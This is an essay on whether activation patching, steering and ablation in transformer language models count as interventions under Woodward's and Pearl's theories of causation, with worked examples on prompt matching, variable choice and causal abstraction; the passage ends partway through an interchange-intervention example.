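# Interventionist theories of causation applied to activation patching

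## Interventions in philosophy and inside neural networks

Interventionism is a family of theories in the philosophy of science about what it means for one thing to cause another. On these theories, X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y. Most of the work in developing these theories goes into specifying which ways of changing X are right. The best-known version is in the philosopher James Woodward's book *Making Things Happen* (2003). The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a closely related mathematical framework, which is now influential among people who draw causal conclusions from data.

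Activation patching is an experimental method for finding out how a neural network produces its output. While a network such as a large language model processes a text, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. To patch the network, a researcher runs it on one text, replaces some of the activations with their values from a run on another text, and checks whether the output changes. A related technique, steering, adds a chosen vector to the activations instead. Researchers treat the change in output as causal evidence, for instance that a certain part of the model makes it answer "Paris". According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), patching allows researchers "to make definitive causal claims".

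A claim that strong depends on overwriting an activation being a valid way to change it. Philosophers worked out what makes a change valid by studying much simpler cases. The two standard ones are a barometer and a useless drug.

### The barometer and the useless drug

When air pressure drops, barometer readings drop too, and storms often follow. The readings correlate with storms well enough to forecast them, but nobody can start a storm by pushing the needle down. Air pressure Z causes both the reading X and the storm Y, and X does not cause Y. We can't learn this from the correlation alone, because it would look the same if X did cause Y.

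An obvious remedy is to change X and see what happens. Several twentieth-century philosophers built theories of causation on this idea, and in 1993 Peter Menzies and Huw Price made it precise by proposing that A causes B if and only if bringing about A would be an effective means for a free agent to bring about B. On this definition, the barometer needle doesn't cause storms, because the correlation between them disappears if an experimenter moves the needle at will.

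Woodward's survey of such theories, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, describes two cases in which free manipulation still misleads. In the first, an experimenter freely decides where to set a barometer needle, but checks the air pressure beforehand and sets the needle low whenever the pressure is low. The needle's position then correlates with storms without causing them. In the second, an experimenter gives patients a drug that has no effect on their illness, but taking medicine raises their hopes and they recover faster, so taking the drug correlates with recovery. The first manipulation misleads because the experimenter's choice depends on the air pressure, and the second because it changes something besides its target.

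Woodward's answer defines the manipulation only by its causes and effects, so it doesn't require a free agent. A human action or a natural process may qualify if it has the right causal history. The definition also covers causes that no one can manipulate. The moon's gravity causes the tides because the tides would be different if something changed the moon's pull without disturbing anything else that moves the sea, even if no physical process could change the pull alone.

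### Woodward's four conditions

Informally, an intervention on X with respect to Y changes X in such a way that any change in Y comes about only through X. The usual word for such a change is surgical. For the exact version Woodward introduces a variable I that stands for the manipulation, with values such as "leave the needle alone" and "pin the needle at the low mark". Strandin (2020), in *Taking Control*, a study of manipulation in theories of causation, quotes the definition from Woodward's book. The variable I qualifies as an intervention variable, for a given X and a given outcome Y, exactly when all four of these conditions hold:

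- **I1.** I causes X. (I → X)
- **I2.** I works as a switch for all the other causes of X. For certain values of I, X depends on I alone: X = g(I), whatever values X's other causes take.
- **I3.** Every directed path from I to Y goes through X, a directed path being a chain of arrows that each run from cause to effect. (I → X → … → Y, and no I → … → Y that avoids X)
- **I4.** I is statistically independent of any variable Z that causes Y along a path that avoids X. (I ⊥ Z)

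Pinning the needle satisfies I1, and it satisfies I2 because a pinned needle no longer responds to the air pressure. If a coin toss decides where the pin goes, I4 also holds. The experimenter who looks at the pressure first violates I4, because the pin's position then depends on the pressure, which causes storms by a path that doesn't go through the needle. The drug trial violates I3 because giving patients the drug raises their hopes, which speed recovery independently of the drug's own action. Giving a comparison group dummy pills fixes this, because both groups then have the same hopes and only the drug varies.

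An intervention is always defined with respect to an outcome. Clamping the needle may be surgical with respect to storms but not with respect to whether the glass cracks. I3 allows other variables to change, including those that X affects on the way to Y, because those changes are part of the connection under test. It rules out only effects on Y that bypass X.

Woodward later relaxed I2 to admit "soft" interventions, which shift X without cutting it off from its usual causes.

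All four conditions use the notion of causing, so the theory cannot explain causation in terms of something more basic. Woodward accepts this but regards the circularity as harmless, because checking whether I is an intervention on X with respect to Y requires facts about how I relates to X and to Y's other causes, but not prior knowledge of whether X causes Y. Strandin argues that the theory is viciously circular as a definition of causation. It is still sound to infer that X causes Y when a manipulation meets the conditions and Y changes, so Strandin recommends keeping interventionism as a theory of intervention and of causal inference. Interpreting an experiment requires only that part of the theory, so this report does not need to settle the dispute over definitions.

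### Total, direct and contributing causes

The word "cause" covers several relations, and interventions help to separate them. Take three variables that obey the equations

Z = 2X
Y = 3Z − 6X

X influences Y by two routes, one through Z and one direct. If X goes up by one, the route through Z adds 6 to Y and the direct route takes 6 away, so no intervention on X alone changes Y. A *total cause* (or net cause) of Y is a variable such that some intervention on it alone changes Y. X is therefore not a total cause of Y. A *direct cause* of Y, relative to a set of variables V, is a variable such that some intervention on it changes Y while further interventions hold all the other variables in V besides Y fixed. X is a direct cause of Y relative to the set containing X, Y and Z. If a separate intervention holds Z at 5, then Y = 15 − 6X, which falls from 15 to 9 as X goes from 0 to 1.

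Whether X is a direct cause of Y depends on the variable set V. Suppose the direct route turns out to run through a fourth variable W, with W = −6X and Y = 3Z + W. The system behaves exactly as before, but X is no longer a direct cause of Y relative to the larger set, because changing X does not change Y when Z and W are both held fixed. X is now a *contributing cause*, which for Woodward requires a chain of direct causes from X to Y and some intervention on X that changes Y while the variables off the chain stay fixed. The route through Z qualifies because Y = 6X when W is held at 0.

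In a chain of direct causes, the first link need not cause the last. Strandin discusses an example called Dog Bites Bomber, in which a dog bites a would-be bomber's right hand, the bomber presses the button with the left hand instead, and the bomb goes off. The bite affects which hand presses the button, and pressing the button affects whether the bomb explodes. But the bomb explodes with or without the bite, so the bite does not cause the explosion. The middle variable distinguishes left from right, a difference that does not affect the explosion.

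Whether X counts as a contributing cause of Y depends on which variables one has listed, so Woodward added a definition that is not relative to a particular variable set in a later exchange with the philosopher Michael Strevens. Under this definition, X is a contributing cause of Y if it is a contributing cause relative to at least one variable set.

Woodward uses the term *invariance*, as in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997), to describe how far a causal relation holds. A relation between X and Y is invariant if it continues to hold under some range of interventions on X, though not necessarily all of them. For example, the stretch of a spring is proportional to the weight hanging from it until the weight is great enough to deform the metal, and within that range the proportionality is causal. The rule that a storm follows a low barometer reading has no such range, because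 it fails as soon as someone moves the needle by hand. Invariance comes in degrees, and a result obtained by setting X to a few values supports a claim about values like those.

### Pearl's do-operator

Pearl starts from a system of equations, each of which represents one mechanism and gives the value of one variable in terms of its direct causes. An intervention on X replaces the equation for X with X = x₀ and leaves the other equations unchanged. Pearl writes this as do(X = x₀). Conditioning on do(X = x₀) differs from conditioning on the observation that X = x₀. For the barometer, P(storm | reading is low) is higher than P(storm), whereas P(storm | do(reading is low)) equals P(storm), because the replaced equation was the only link between the reading and the pressure. Two systems can agree on every observation and still predict different results of an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia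 of Philosophy gives the example Y = aX + U, Z = bX + cY + V, where U and V are unmeasured influences. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = dX + W, with d = b + ac and W = cU + V. The rewritten system fits the same data, but Y is no longer a cause of Z in it, so the two systems disagree about what happens to Z when someone sets Y.

Pearl's do-operator is an operation on equations and doesn't specify how anyone would carry it out. Woodward's definition of an intervention concerns a particular manipulation and a particular outcome, so it can serve as a checklist for an actual experiment. Pearl also keeps every mechanism intact except the one that sets X. This apparently includes the mechanism from X to Y, which makes the account circular if the aim is to define what it is for X to cause Y. For Pearl, the causal effect of x on Y is the whole distribution of Y under do(X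 = x), including contributions from Y's other causes. In Woodward's framework, the natural measure is the difference between the values Y takes under two settings of X with the background held constant. Experiments on neural networks usually report differences of this kind.

### Inside a transformer

A neural network comes close to being one of Pearl's systems already. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing causal claims about networks, writes a small one as

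H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂)

where X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are activations and Y is the output. Once the input is fixed, every later value follows, with no unmeasured influences. Patching replaces the value of an internal variable during a run. Experimenters on weather or patients can only envy this arrangement: a researcher can read every variable, set any of them, and rerun the very same case with one thing altered.

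Current language models are mostly transformers, whose layout Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe in a form that suits such experiments. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. From then on each token position has a running vector of its own, the residual stream. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in the largest. The stream passes through a sequence of layers, and each layer holds two kinds of component. Attention heads move information: a head reads from the stream at some positions and writes to the stream at another. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a small network of neurons that works on each position separately. If r is the stream on entering a layer with k heads, then, leaving out some rescaling,

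r′ = r + h₁(r) + … + h_k(r)
r″ = r′ + MLP(r′)

and r″ goes on to the next layer. At the end the model converts the stream at the last position into one score for each token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and the token with the highest logit is the likeliest next word.

Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream at any point is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier components. A contribution stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it. The heads in a layer also work independently of each other, so a researcher can subtract one head's contribution and add another in its place. This replacement changes the final logits directly, and it also changes the input to every later component, because they all read from the same stream.

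### Activation patching, step by step

In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, the philosophers Millière and Buckner explain the basic experiment using two prompts that differ in one word.

1. Run the model on "The capital of France is", the source prompt, and store its activations. The model answers "Paris".
2. Run it on "The capital of Germany is", the base prompt. It answers "Berlin".
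3. Run it on the Germany prompt again, but overwrite one chosen activation, say the output of one attention head at the last position, with the value stored from the France run. The rest of the computation then proceeds as usual.

If the third run moves towards "Paris", the head's output presumably carries something that makes the difference between the two answers. The researcher repeats the third step for each head, layer and position of interest and plots the effects. The informative patches lie between two extremes whose results follow from the layout alone. Assuming each country name is a single token, overwriting the stream at that token before the first layer turns the Germany run into the France run, because the prompts differ nowhere else. Overwriting the stream at the last position after the last layer simply copies the France run's answer.

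To measure the movement, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend the logit difference, here LD = logit("Paris") − logit("Berlin"). They rescale it so that 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it restored the source answer completely:

effect = (LD_patched − LD_base) / (LD_source − LD_base)

As an example with invented numbers, if LD is 5 on the France prompt, −5 on the Germany prompt and 2 in the patched run, the effect is (2 + 5) / (5 + 5) = 0.7. The effect is below 0 if the patch pushes LD below its Germany value, and above 1 if it pushes LD above its France value. The probability of "Paris" is an alternative measure, but it can miss components that work against that answer, because it is already near zero in the Germany run and can barely fall further, while the logit difference can still drop.

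A patch can only reveal what differs between the two prompts. The France and Germany prompts are both in English and both ask for the capital of a country, so a component that handles any of those shared facts has nearly the same activation in both runs, and patching it has little effect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) make use of this in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. To study how a model completes "The Colosseum is in", one can patch in activations from "The Louvre is in" to locate the handling of the landmark, or from an Italian version of the sentence to locate the handling of the language. The experimenter's choice of prompts largely determines what X is in the experiment.

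The method has several names, including causal tracing and interchange intervention, and can be run in two directions. Researchers often call the prompt with the behaviour of interest clean and the other one corrupted. *Denoising* puts clean values into the corrupted run, as in the France example, and tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. *Noising* puts corrupted values into the clean run and tests whether an activation is necessary to keep it. The two tests can give different results. If a behaviour needs both components A and B, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one does not bring it back. *PatchLens* (2026), which teaches the method to non-experts, uses the same three runs with the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and takes a shift towards "Paris" to mean that the activation was "causally sufficient" in the context of the other prompt.

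*Ablation* needs no second prompt. It removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero, to its average over many texts, or to its value on a random input. *Steering* adds a multiple of a chosen vector to the activations. For example, researchers studied Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, and found directions in its activations that correspond to the state of each square. When they pushed the representation of an empty square towards "occupied by the current player", the model's predictions of legal moves changed to match the altered board.

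### The case for interventions on networks

Millière and Buckner turn to these methods because the alternatives don't establish what causes a model's behaviour. A model may score well on a test because it has memorised the answers. Probing, which trains a separate classifier to read some property off a model's activations, shows that the information is there but not that the model uses it. They compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond still would not represent the word in any meaningful sense. On the accounts they rely on, an activation pattern represents something only if it carries the information, influences behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and can get things wrong. Probing tests only the first of these conditions.

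Millière and Buckner cite Woodward in arguing that finding out about influence requires intervention. They adopt his definition of a direct cause and compare experiments on networks to gene knockouts and optogenetics, the control of neurons by light. The link to Woodward is closest for a method that removes one property, such as grammatical number, from a model's activations and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. They call this method "directly inspired" by counterfactual accounts like Woodward's, and they compare it to an intervention that cuts one variable's links to a system while leaving the system's other mechanisms intact. Activation patching is a related method. When the patched model answers "Paris" to a question about Germany, they take this as evidence that the patched component encodes information "causally implicated" in the behaviour.

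That is a more careful phrase than "definitive causal claims", and Millière and Buckner also warn of illusions that arise from spurious features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a long treatment of deep learning theory, lists more specific risks: a patch may change several correlated variables together, it may put the network into a state that no ordinary input produces, and other circuits may implement the same behaviour. Changing several variables together repeats the problem with the useless drug if one of the extra variables affects the output by its own path, because the manipulation then violates I3. The other two risks do not correspond as exactly to any of the four conditions. Whether patching applies Woodward's idea to networks, or only resembles it, therefore depends on what the variable X is when a researcher copies a vector from the France run into the Germany run, and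 on whether the copying changes X in a way that satisfies I1 to I4.

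## Whether overwriting an activation counts as an intervention

The four conditions are easiest to check when we assume nothing about what X represents. Let X be the vector that one attention head outputs at the last token position, and let Y be the logit difference between "Paris" and "Berlin". The base prompt is "The capital of Germany is" in every run. The manipulation I has two settings: leave the head's output alone, or replace it with the vector that the same head produced on the France prompt.

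### One vector on one prompt

I1 holds because a line of code writes the new vector, so I causes X.

The head normally computes its output from the residual stream. After the overwrite, later components read the France vector regardless of what the stream contained, so I2 holds too. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when researchers disable parts of a language model. Their paper, *The Hydra Effect*, describes such a patch as an intervention in Pearl's sense, which removes all the arrows into the variable it sets.

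The useless drug failed condition I3, but a patch satisfies it because the code changes one array of numbers and leaves the weights and all other computations alone. The rest of the run can therefore differ only where a component reads the changed vector, directly or through other components.

The second version of Woodward's conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires I to leave every cause of Y unchanged except those on the path from I through X to Y. A researcher can check whether a patch meets this requirement. A transformer language model computes from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier positions to later ones, so patching one head at the last position in layer 12 should not change any values in layers 1 to 11, in the other heads of layer 12, or at earlier positions. If any of these values differ between the patched and unpatched runs, the code has a bug.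 For instance, it may have overwritten an array that another component also reads.

Zero ablation can disturb the normalisation steps later in the network without violating I3. Those steps rescale the stream by its overall size, so changing one head's output slightly changes how later components read all the others. But normalisation acts on the stream after the head has written to it, so the path is I → X → normalisation → Y, which goes through X, as I3 allows. Mechanistic Validity's *Woodward Interventionism*, an undated project page, suggests that zero ablation may fail to be surgical because a value of exactly zero is unnatural and can disturb these steps, but that disturbance is not a breach of I3. The problem with unnatural values is that they make it harder to tell what a result shows about the network's ordinary operation.

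I4 holds because there is only one prompt. Everything else that affects Y has the same value in both runs, and a quantity that never varies cannot correlate with I. The encyclopedia writes the causal effect of changing X from x′ to x as

Y_do(x),B − Y_do(x′),B

where B stands for the background circumstances. Here B is the Germany prompt together with the model's weights, and with the invented numbers used earlier the effect is 2 − (−5) = 7. A drug trial can never observe both terms for the same patient at the same time, so it has to compare averages across groups. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) draws a similar line between an average shift over many prompts and the claim that ablating a component would have changed the output on one particular prompt. The second claim requires a model that specifies what stays fixed. A network's own code is such a model,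 so a researcher can settle the claim for one prompt by running the ablation.

Overwriting a raw activation on a fixed prompt is therefore an intervention in Woodward's strict sense. It supports a modest causal claim, such as that replacing one vector with another on this prompt raises the logit difference by 7. Knowing only that X causes Y is not very informative, because changing almost any component that feeds into the output will change the output at least slightly. According to *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026), interventions on single neurons reveal a causal link to every neuron downstream and so reproduce the network's architecture, which its designers already knew. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues similarly argue in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) that weights and activation functions already account for everything a deep learning model does, so no causal facts remain unknown at the lowest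 level. Researchers learn something new only from the size and direction of the effects, and from how these vary between components and prompts.

Measuring those sizes takes one run per component, which is slow for a large model. A faster method, attribution patching, estimates all the effects together by multiplying the change in each activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to small changes in that activation. *Agentic Large Language Models* recommends it for finding candidates to test with exact patching. Attribution patching doesn't overwrite any activations, so it predicts the results of interventions without performing them. Its predictions can be wrong when the output does not respond in proportion to the change.

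### Many prompts, and how the source prompt is chosen

Most studies report a score averaged over many prompts. According to *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, such a score is an average over a population of intervention tests, so it depends on how the experimenter picks the prompts and components. Experimenters usually choose each source prompt to go with its base prompt. The vector they write in then depends on the base prompt, much as a barometer reading depends on the air pressure when the experimenter checks the pressure before setting the needle.

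Suppose a researcher runs the France/Germany patch in both directions. The table continues the invented numbers, on the assumption that the head and the rest of the network contribute separately to the logit difference.

| Base prompt | Head's vector from the Germany run | Head's vector from the France run |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | −5 | 2 |
| France | −2 | 5 |

The −5 and the 5 come from ordinary runs, and the 2 and the −2 come from patched runs. Along each row, replacing the Germany vector with the France vector adds 7, which is the head's effect. Down each column, replacing the Germany prompt with the France prompt adds 3 through all the other routes.

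Suppose the researcher compares only the two patched runs. The France vector gives 2 and the Germany vector gives −2, a difference of 4. This is 7 − 3, because each vector went into the other country's prompt. If the head had no effect, the comparison would be even more misleading. The France vector would give −5 and the Germany vector 5, so the France vector would appear to push the model towards "Berlin".

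Matched pairs therefore violate I4 when a researcher compares patched runs with one another. They cause no problem when the researcher subtracts the unpatched run's output from the patched run's output on the same base prompt, because the prompt's influence by other routes is the same in both runs and cancels out. The rescaled effect score includes this subtraction for each pair.

Even after subtraction, an average effect may not show the effect on each prompt. Eberhardt's *Direct Cause* describes a system in which R occurs with probability 0.2 when two binary variables S and W are equal, and 0.8 when they differ. If W is 1 half of the time, R occurs half of the time whatever S is, so an experimenter who randomises S and ignores W finds no effect. Similarly, a head that pushes towards the right answer on half of the prompts and away from it on the other half can have an average effect of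 zero. Measuring the effect on each prompt would reveal this.

The usual way to restore independence is to draw the source at random, just as the barometer needle was set by coin toss. If the choice of source is independent of the base prompt, even comparisons among patched runs are fair. McGrath and colleagues replaced a layer's output with its outputs on 15 other prompts from a collection of factual statements. The results varied greatly between replacements, and they concluded that the method needs a reasonably large sample.

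Randomising can also undo the matching between prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend prompts that differ in one respect, so that the patch isolates it, but a source drawn from a varied collection may differ in language, topic and sentence structure all at once. A compromise is to keep the sentence "The capital of … is" and draw the base and source countries independently, so that they sometimes coincide. If the researcher always excludes the base country, the source depends on the base, and with only two countries the base determines the source completely, as in the patched runs above. Draws that coincide also test the code, because patching a vector from the France run into the France run should change nothing.

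### Hard and soft interventions

Steering differs from patching with respect to I2. If f(r) is the vector that a component would compute from the residual stream r, v is the chosen vector and α is the steering strength, then

patching: X = v
steering: X = f(r) + αv

A steered vector still depends on the input text, so steering is what Eberhardt and Scheines (2007), in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, call a parametric, or soft, intervention. Overwriting the vector is a structural, or hard, one. A hard intervention makes the target variable X independent of its usual causes, whereas a soft one changes how X depends on them. In both kinds, the intervention must be a direct cause of X and of nothing else, and must have no causes of its own in the system. To study the effect of income on health, for example, an experimenter could assign incomes at random, which is hard, or add $10,000 a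 year to each person's income, which is soft because incomes would still reflect education and family background. Sometimes only a soft intervention is possible. Eberhardt and Scheines cite the philosopher John Campbell, who argued that nobody can perform a hard intervention on a mental state, since a belief always depends partly on earlier beliefs and experiences.

Woodward's 2003 definition admits only hard interventions, as Eberhardt points out, so steering qualifies only under the later, relaxed version of I2. The distinction hardly matters on a single prompt, because f(r) is then a fixed vector and adding αv produces exactly the same run as overwriting X with f(r) + αv.

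The difference matters across many prompts because the steered vector still varies with the prompt, and the prompt also affects the output by other routes. A correlation between the steered vector and the output may therefore come from the prompt alone, so the researcher should relate the output to α instead. If the researcher sets α independently of the prompt, and α affects the output only through X, then any change in the output as α varies shows that X causes Y. Eberhardt and Scheines show that this reasoning works even when an unmeasured common cause affects both X and Y, because the intervention on X would not correlate with Y if X had no effect on Y. Economists rely on the same structure when they use instrumental variables.

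A soft intervention can reveal a cause that hard ones miss. Eberhardt constructs a system with three observed variables, x, y and z, and two hidden ones, one of which, v, affects both y and z. In some circumstances x lowers the probability of z by 0.15 when v = 1 and raises it by 0.10 when v = 0. Since v = 1 in 40% of cases, these effects cancel exactly (0.4 × 0.15 = 0.6 × 0.10), and no combination of hard interventions on x, y and z shows that x affects z directly. But suppose an experimenter raises the probability that y = 1 from 0.80 to 0.85 when x and v are both 1. Then v = 1 in more than 40% of the cases where x and y are both 1, and the effects no longer cancel. A hard intervention on y cannot achieve this because it cuts the link from v to y.

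The choice between hard and soft interventions matters most when the causal structure is unknown. Eberhardt and Scheines prove that, if there are no hidden common causes, one experiment with soft interventions on many variables at once can recover all the causal arrows among N variables. Hard interventions may take up to log₂(N) + 1 experiments, because each one removes the arrows into its target. The soft method can fail when there are hidden common causes. Neither difference matters much in a neural network, where the researcher already knows the arrows and can read every variable.

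Some steering experiments hold a feature at a set strength by adjusting the amount added on each input so that the activation vector always has the same component along one direction. This is a hard intervention on that one coordinate, while the other coordinates still depend on the input. Geiger and colleagues define a broader class of operations that covers such cases, called interventionals, which are rules that turn a variable's old mechanism into a new one. They introduced these because hard and soft interventions, as they define them, replace whole mechanisms and so cannot isolate a quantity that is spread over several variables.

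### Whether a computation graph is a causal graph

The argument so far has assumed that the arrows in a network's computation graph are causal. Many researchers take this for granted. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) says that network architectures can be "trivially" interpreted as structural causal models. McGrath and colleagues use the heading "the compute graph is the causal graph".

A critic can object that a neural network is a mathematical function and that functions don't cause anything. Replacing 3 with 5 in 3 + 4 changes the sum from 7 to 9, but the number 3 does not cause the number 7. *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* presents machine learning systems as primarily mathematical, whereas Erasmus and colleagues (2021) describe the operations in a medical imaging network as causal processes.

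The objection is right about functions. The equations Z = 2X and Y = 3Z − 6X, from the discussion of total and direct causes, define the same function of X as Y = 0 does, and nothing about that function makes Z an intermediate cause. But an experimenter patches a running program, which is a physical process. A machine that runs the two equations stores a number for Z before it computes Y, and if someone overwrites that number with 5, the machine outputs 15 − 6X. A machine that runs Y = 0 stores no such number and always outputs 0. The two machines compute the same function but differ causally. The graph of the first program shows which stored numbers the machine reads to compute which others. Its arrows also have a direction that the algebra lacks, since overwriting Z changes Y, but overwriting Y afterwards does not change Z.

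This is enough for an interventionist. Some rival theories require a continuous physical process that carries energy or another conserved quantity from cause to effect. A computer chip seems to meet this requirement, because electrical signals carry the stored values between memory and the circuits that do the arithmetic.

The graph does not match the computation that actually runs in every detail. Fast implementations often combine the outputs of all the heads in a layer in one operation and never store one head's contribution, so the researcher has to run slightly different code that computes it separately. The two programs give the same outputs apart from rounding errors, but strictly speaking the patch is an intervention on the second program.

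### Comparison with experiments on brains

In neuroscience, it is often doubtful whether a manipulation satisfies I3. A lesion that destroys one brain region may also cut fibres that pass through it between other regions, so an animal can lose an ability for reasons unrelated to the cells in that region. In optogenetics, the light warms the tissue, and warming alone can change how neurons fire. Experimenters can control for this by shining the same light on animals whose neurons lack the light-sensitive protein. Another difficulty is that they cannot replay exactly the same brain state with one neuron altered.

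Geiger and colleagues note that researchers can measure and manipulate even the smallest variables in a neural network with perfect precision. Millière and Buckner write that neuroscientists "cannot currently aspire to" this degree of control. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare researchers with this access to a physicist who could measure and move every atom at will. They add that the access does not by itself bring understanding, because the variables that would explain a network's behaviour are generally not its neurons or weights. Researchers have to posit and discover those variables, as physicists did with subatomic particles.

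A researcher who runs the France/Germany experiment wants to conclude that the head's representation of the country makes the model answer "Paris", not just that replacing one vector with another raises a logit difference by 7. For that conclusion, X is the country that the vector stands for, so the researcher has to decide which vectors stand for which countries. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins* (2025), a philosophical study of computational explanation, warns that lax rules for this kind of mapping may admit too many claims about what a system represents. The overwrite also changes every other property in which the two vectors differ, so a patch that satisfies I3 for the vector can violate it for the country.

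## Which variables a patch is about

The four conditions apply to a variable X that someone has already chosen. In medicine or weather forecasting the choice is often easy, because people have long measured doses and air pressure. A network has thousands of numbers at each layer, none labelled "country", so a researcher who claims that the head's country makes the model answer "Paris" has constructed that variable. If the variable is badly constructed, the claim can lack a definite meaning even when the manipulation is flawless.

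### Total cholesterol

The standard example of a badly chosen variable is total cholesterol. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), imagine researchers who conclude from observational data that high cholesterol causes heart disease, and who recommend diets that lower it. Unknown to them, there are two kinds of cholesterol. LDL causes heart disease and HDL prevents it. In the invented numbers of the example, each kind is either low or high:

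| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0.4 |
| high | low | medium | 0.1 |
| low | high | medium | 0.8 |
| high | high | high | 0.3 |

Suppose a doctor sets a patient's total cholesterol to medium. The patient's risk is then 0.1 if the treatment raised HDL and 0.8 if it raised LDL. The average risk in the population is about 0.48 (20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other), so the same instruction could cut the risk to a fifth of the average or raise it two thirds above. A randomised trial would not remove the ambiguity, because it would measure the risk only for its particular drug or diet, and its data would not show that another way of reaching "medium" gives a different figure.

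Unlike the useless drug, the treatment here may change nothing but its target. The trouble is that "medium" covers two states with opposite effects.

Lumping is sometimes harmless. Spirtes and Scheines change the example so that both ways of reaching medium total cholesterol give a 0.3 risk of heart disease, compared with 0.1 for low and 0.8 for high. Setting total cholesterol now has a definite effect on heart disease. But in their example HDL also causes another illness, with probability 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when it is low, and total cholesterol still has no definite effect on that illness. A variable can therefore suit one study and not another, as Dong (2022) argues in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*.

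In 2016 Woodward proposed judging variables by how well they serve a goal. Rice (2024), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, lists his seven criteria for the goal of causal explanation. Good variables are clear targets for manipulation, have unambiguous effects when manipulated, and can in principle change independently of each other. They satisfy the causal Markov condition: once a variable's direct causes are fixed, it carries no further information about anything except its own effects. The relations between them are as close to deterministic as possible and stay stable when background conditions change. A causal graph built from them shows the causal dependencies accurately.

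Total cholesterol fails the criterion of unambiguous effects because it lumps together HDL and LDL. A head's raw output vector meets nearly all the criteria, since overwriting it has an exact and repeatable result, but it does badly on stability. "Replacing this list of numbers with that list raises the logit difference by 7" holds for one prompt, and nobody would expect it to hold for the next. Researchers want the variable "country" because a claim about countries might carry over to new prompts. But "country" also lumps together many vectors. The head outputs somewhat different vectors on "The capital of France is" and "The largest city in France is", and both count as "France". If the two shift the answer by different amounts on the same base prompt, then "set the country to France" is as ambiguous as "set cholesterol to medium". This is easy to check by patching in France vectors from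 several sentences and comparing the results.

Rice thinks that Woodward's criteria don't go far enough, because scientists choose variables mostly from those their measurements and mathematics allow them to model. Rice calls this the "tyranny of availability" and concludes that the variables in a successful model are at most the best of the available ones. The same applies to networks, where the candidates below are popular partly because code can overwrite them easily or because standard training methods can find them.

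### Neurons, heads, directions and latents

Neurons are the oldest candidate. An MLP applies its non-linear function to each neuron separately, which distinguishes single neurons from arbitrary combinations of them. The evidence that networks use neurons as units is mostly indirect, such as the unusually large activations of some individual neurons. However, Andrej Karpathy found as early as 2015 that a single neuron in a language model could carry meaningful information. The main objection to treating neurons as the variables is that many of them respond to several unrelated concepts.

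By design, each attention head writes a separate vector, which a researcher can patch without training anything or assuming anything about how the network stores concepts. But heads are coarse variables, because one head's output can carry several pieces of information at once, and a patch transfers all of them.

A third option is to look for directions, or for subspaces spanned by several directions. The Othello steering experiments used directions. The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that networks store concepts in this way, with single neurons as a special case. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites evidence that pretrained language models contain linear features that no single direction can capture. But a space of thousands of dimensions contains infinitely many directions, so researchers need a way to choose among them.

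Sparse autoencoders pick out variables automatically. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. The amount of each direction in the sum is called a latent. Many latents are easy for people to describe, and the researcher doesn't have to guess beforehand which concepts to look for. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that this establishes little. Training yields one set of directions that reconstructs the data sparsely, but other sets might do so equally well. Automatically written descriptions of latents can score highly even on random structure. A sparse autoencoder may also split one concept across several latents, so that no single latent is the right one to patch.

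### Causal abstraction

All four candidates divide up the activations, but none connects the resulting parts to a concept such as "country". Causal abstraction is a theory of that connection. Its formal version comes from work on systems such as the weather. According to Geiger and colleagues, people can understand such systems only by grouping many small variables into a few large ones.

The theory involves a detailed model L, here the network, and a simple model H, the researcher's hypothesis about what the network computes. A map τ connects them. It assigns each variable in H a group of activations in L, along with a function that turns the values of that group into a value of the variable. The groups must not overlap, and some activations may belong to no group. The map also translates interventions: setting a whole group of activations to certain values corresponds to setting the matching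 variable in H to the value those activations stand for. Write ω(I) for the translation of an intervention I. Then H is a causal abstraction of L if, for every such I,

τ(state of L under I) = state of H under ω(I)

Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same state as translating the intervention and then carrying it out on the simple model.

This condition rules out the cholesterol mistake. Let L contain HDL, LDL and heart disease, and let H contain total cholesterol and heart disease. Raising only HDL and raising only LDL both translate to "set total cholesterol to medium", so the equation requires both to have the same effect on heart disease. The equation fails for the first set of numbers and holds for the second. Likewise, "country" is a legitimate variable in H only if all the vectors that stand for France affect the rest of H in the same way.

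A post from the Stanford AI Lab illustrates the method with a network that adds three numbers correctly. Nobody knows how the network does it. One hypothesis is that it first adds a and b to get a partial sum S, keeps c separately, and then adds S and c:

S = a + b
output = S + c

The test is an *interchange intervention*, which is activation patching with a prediction attached.

1. Run the hypothesis on the inputs 1, 3, 5. The partial sum is S = 4 and the output is 9.
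2. Run it on 4, 5, 6. Now S = 9 and the output is 15.
3. Return to 1, 3, 5, but replace S = 4 with the recorded value 9. The output should be 9 + 5 = 14.
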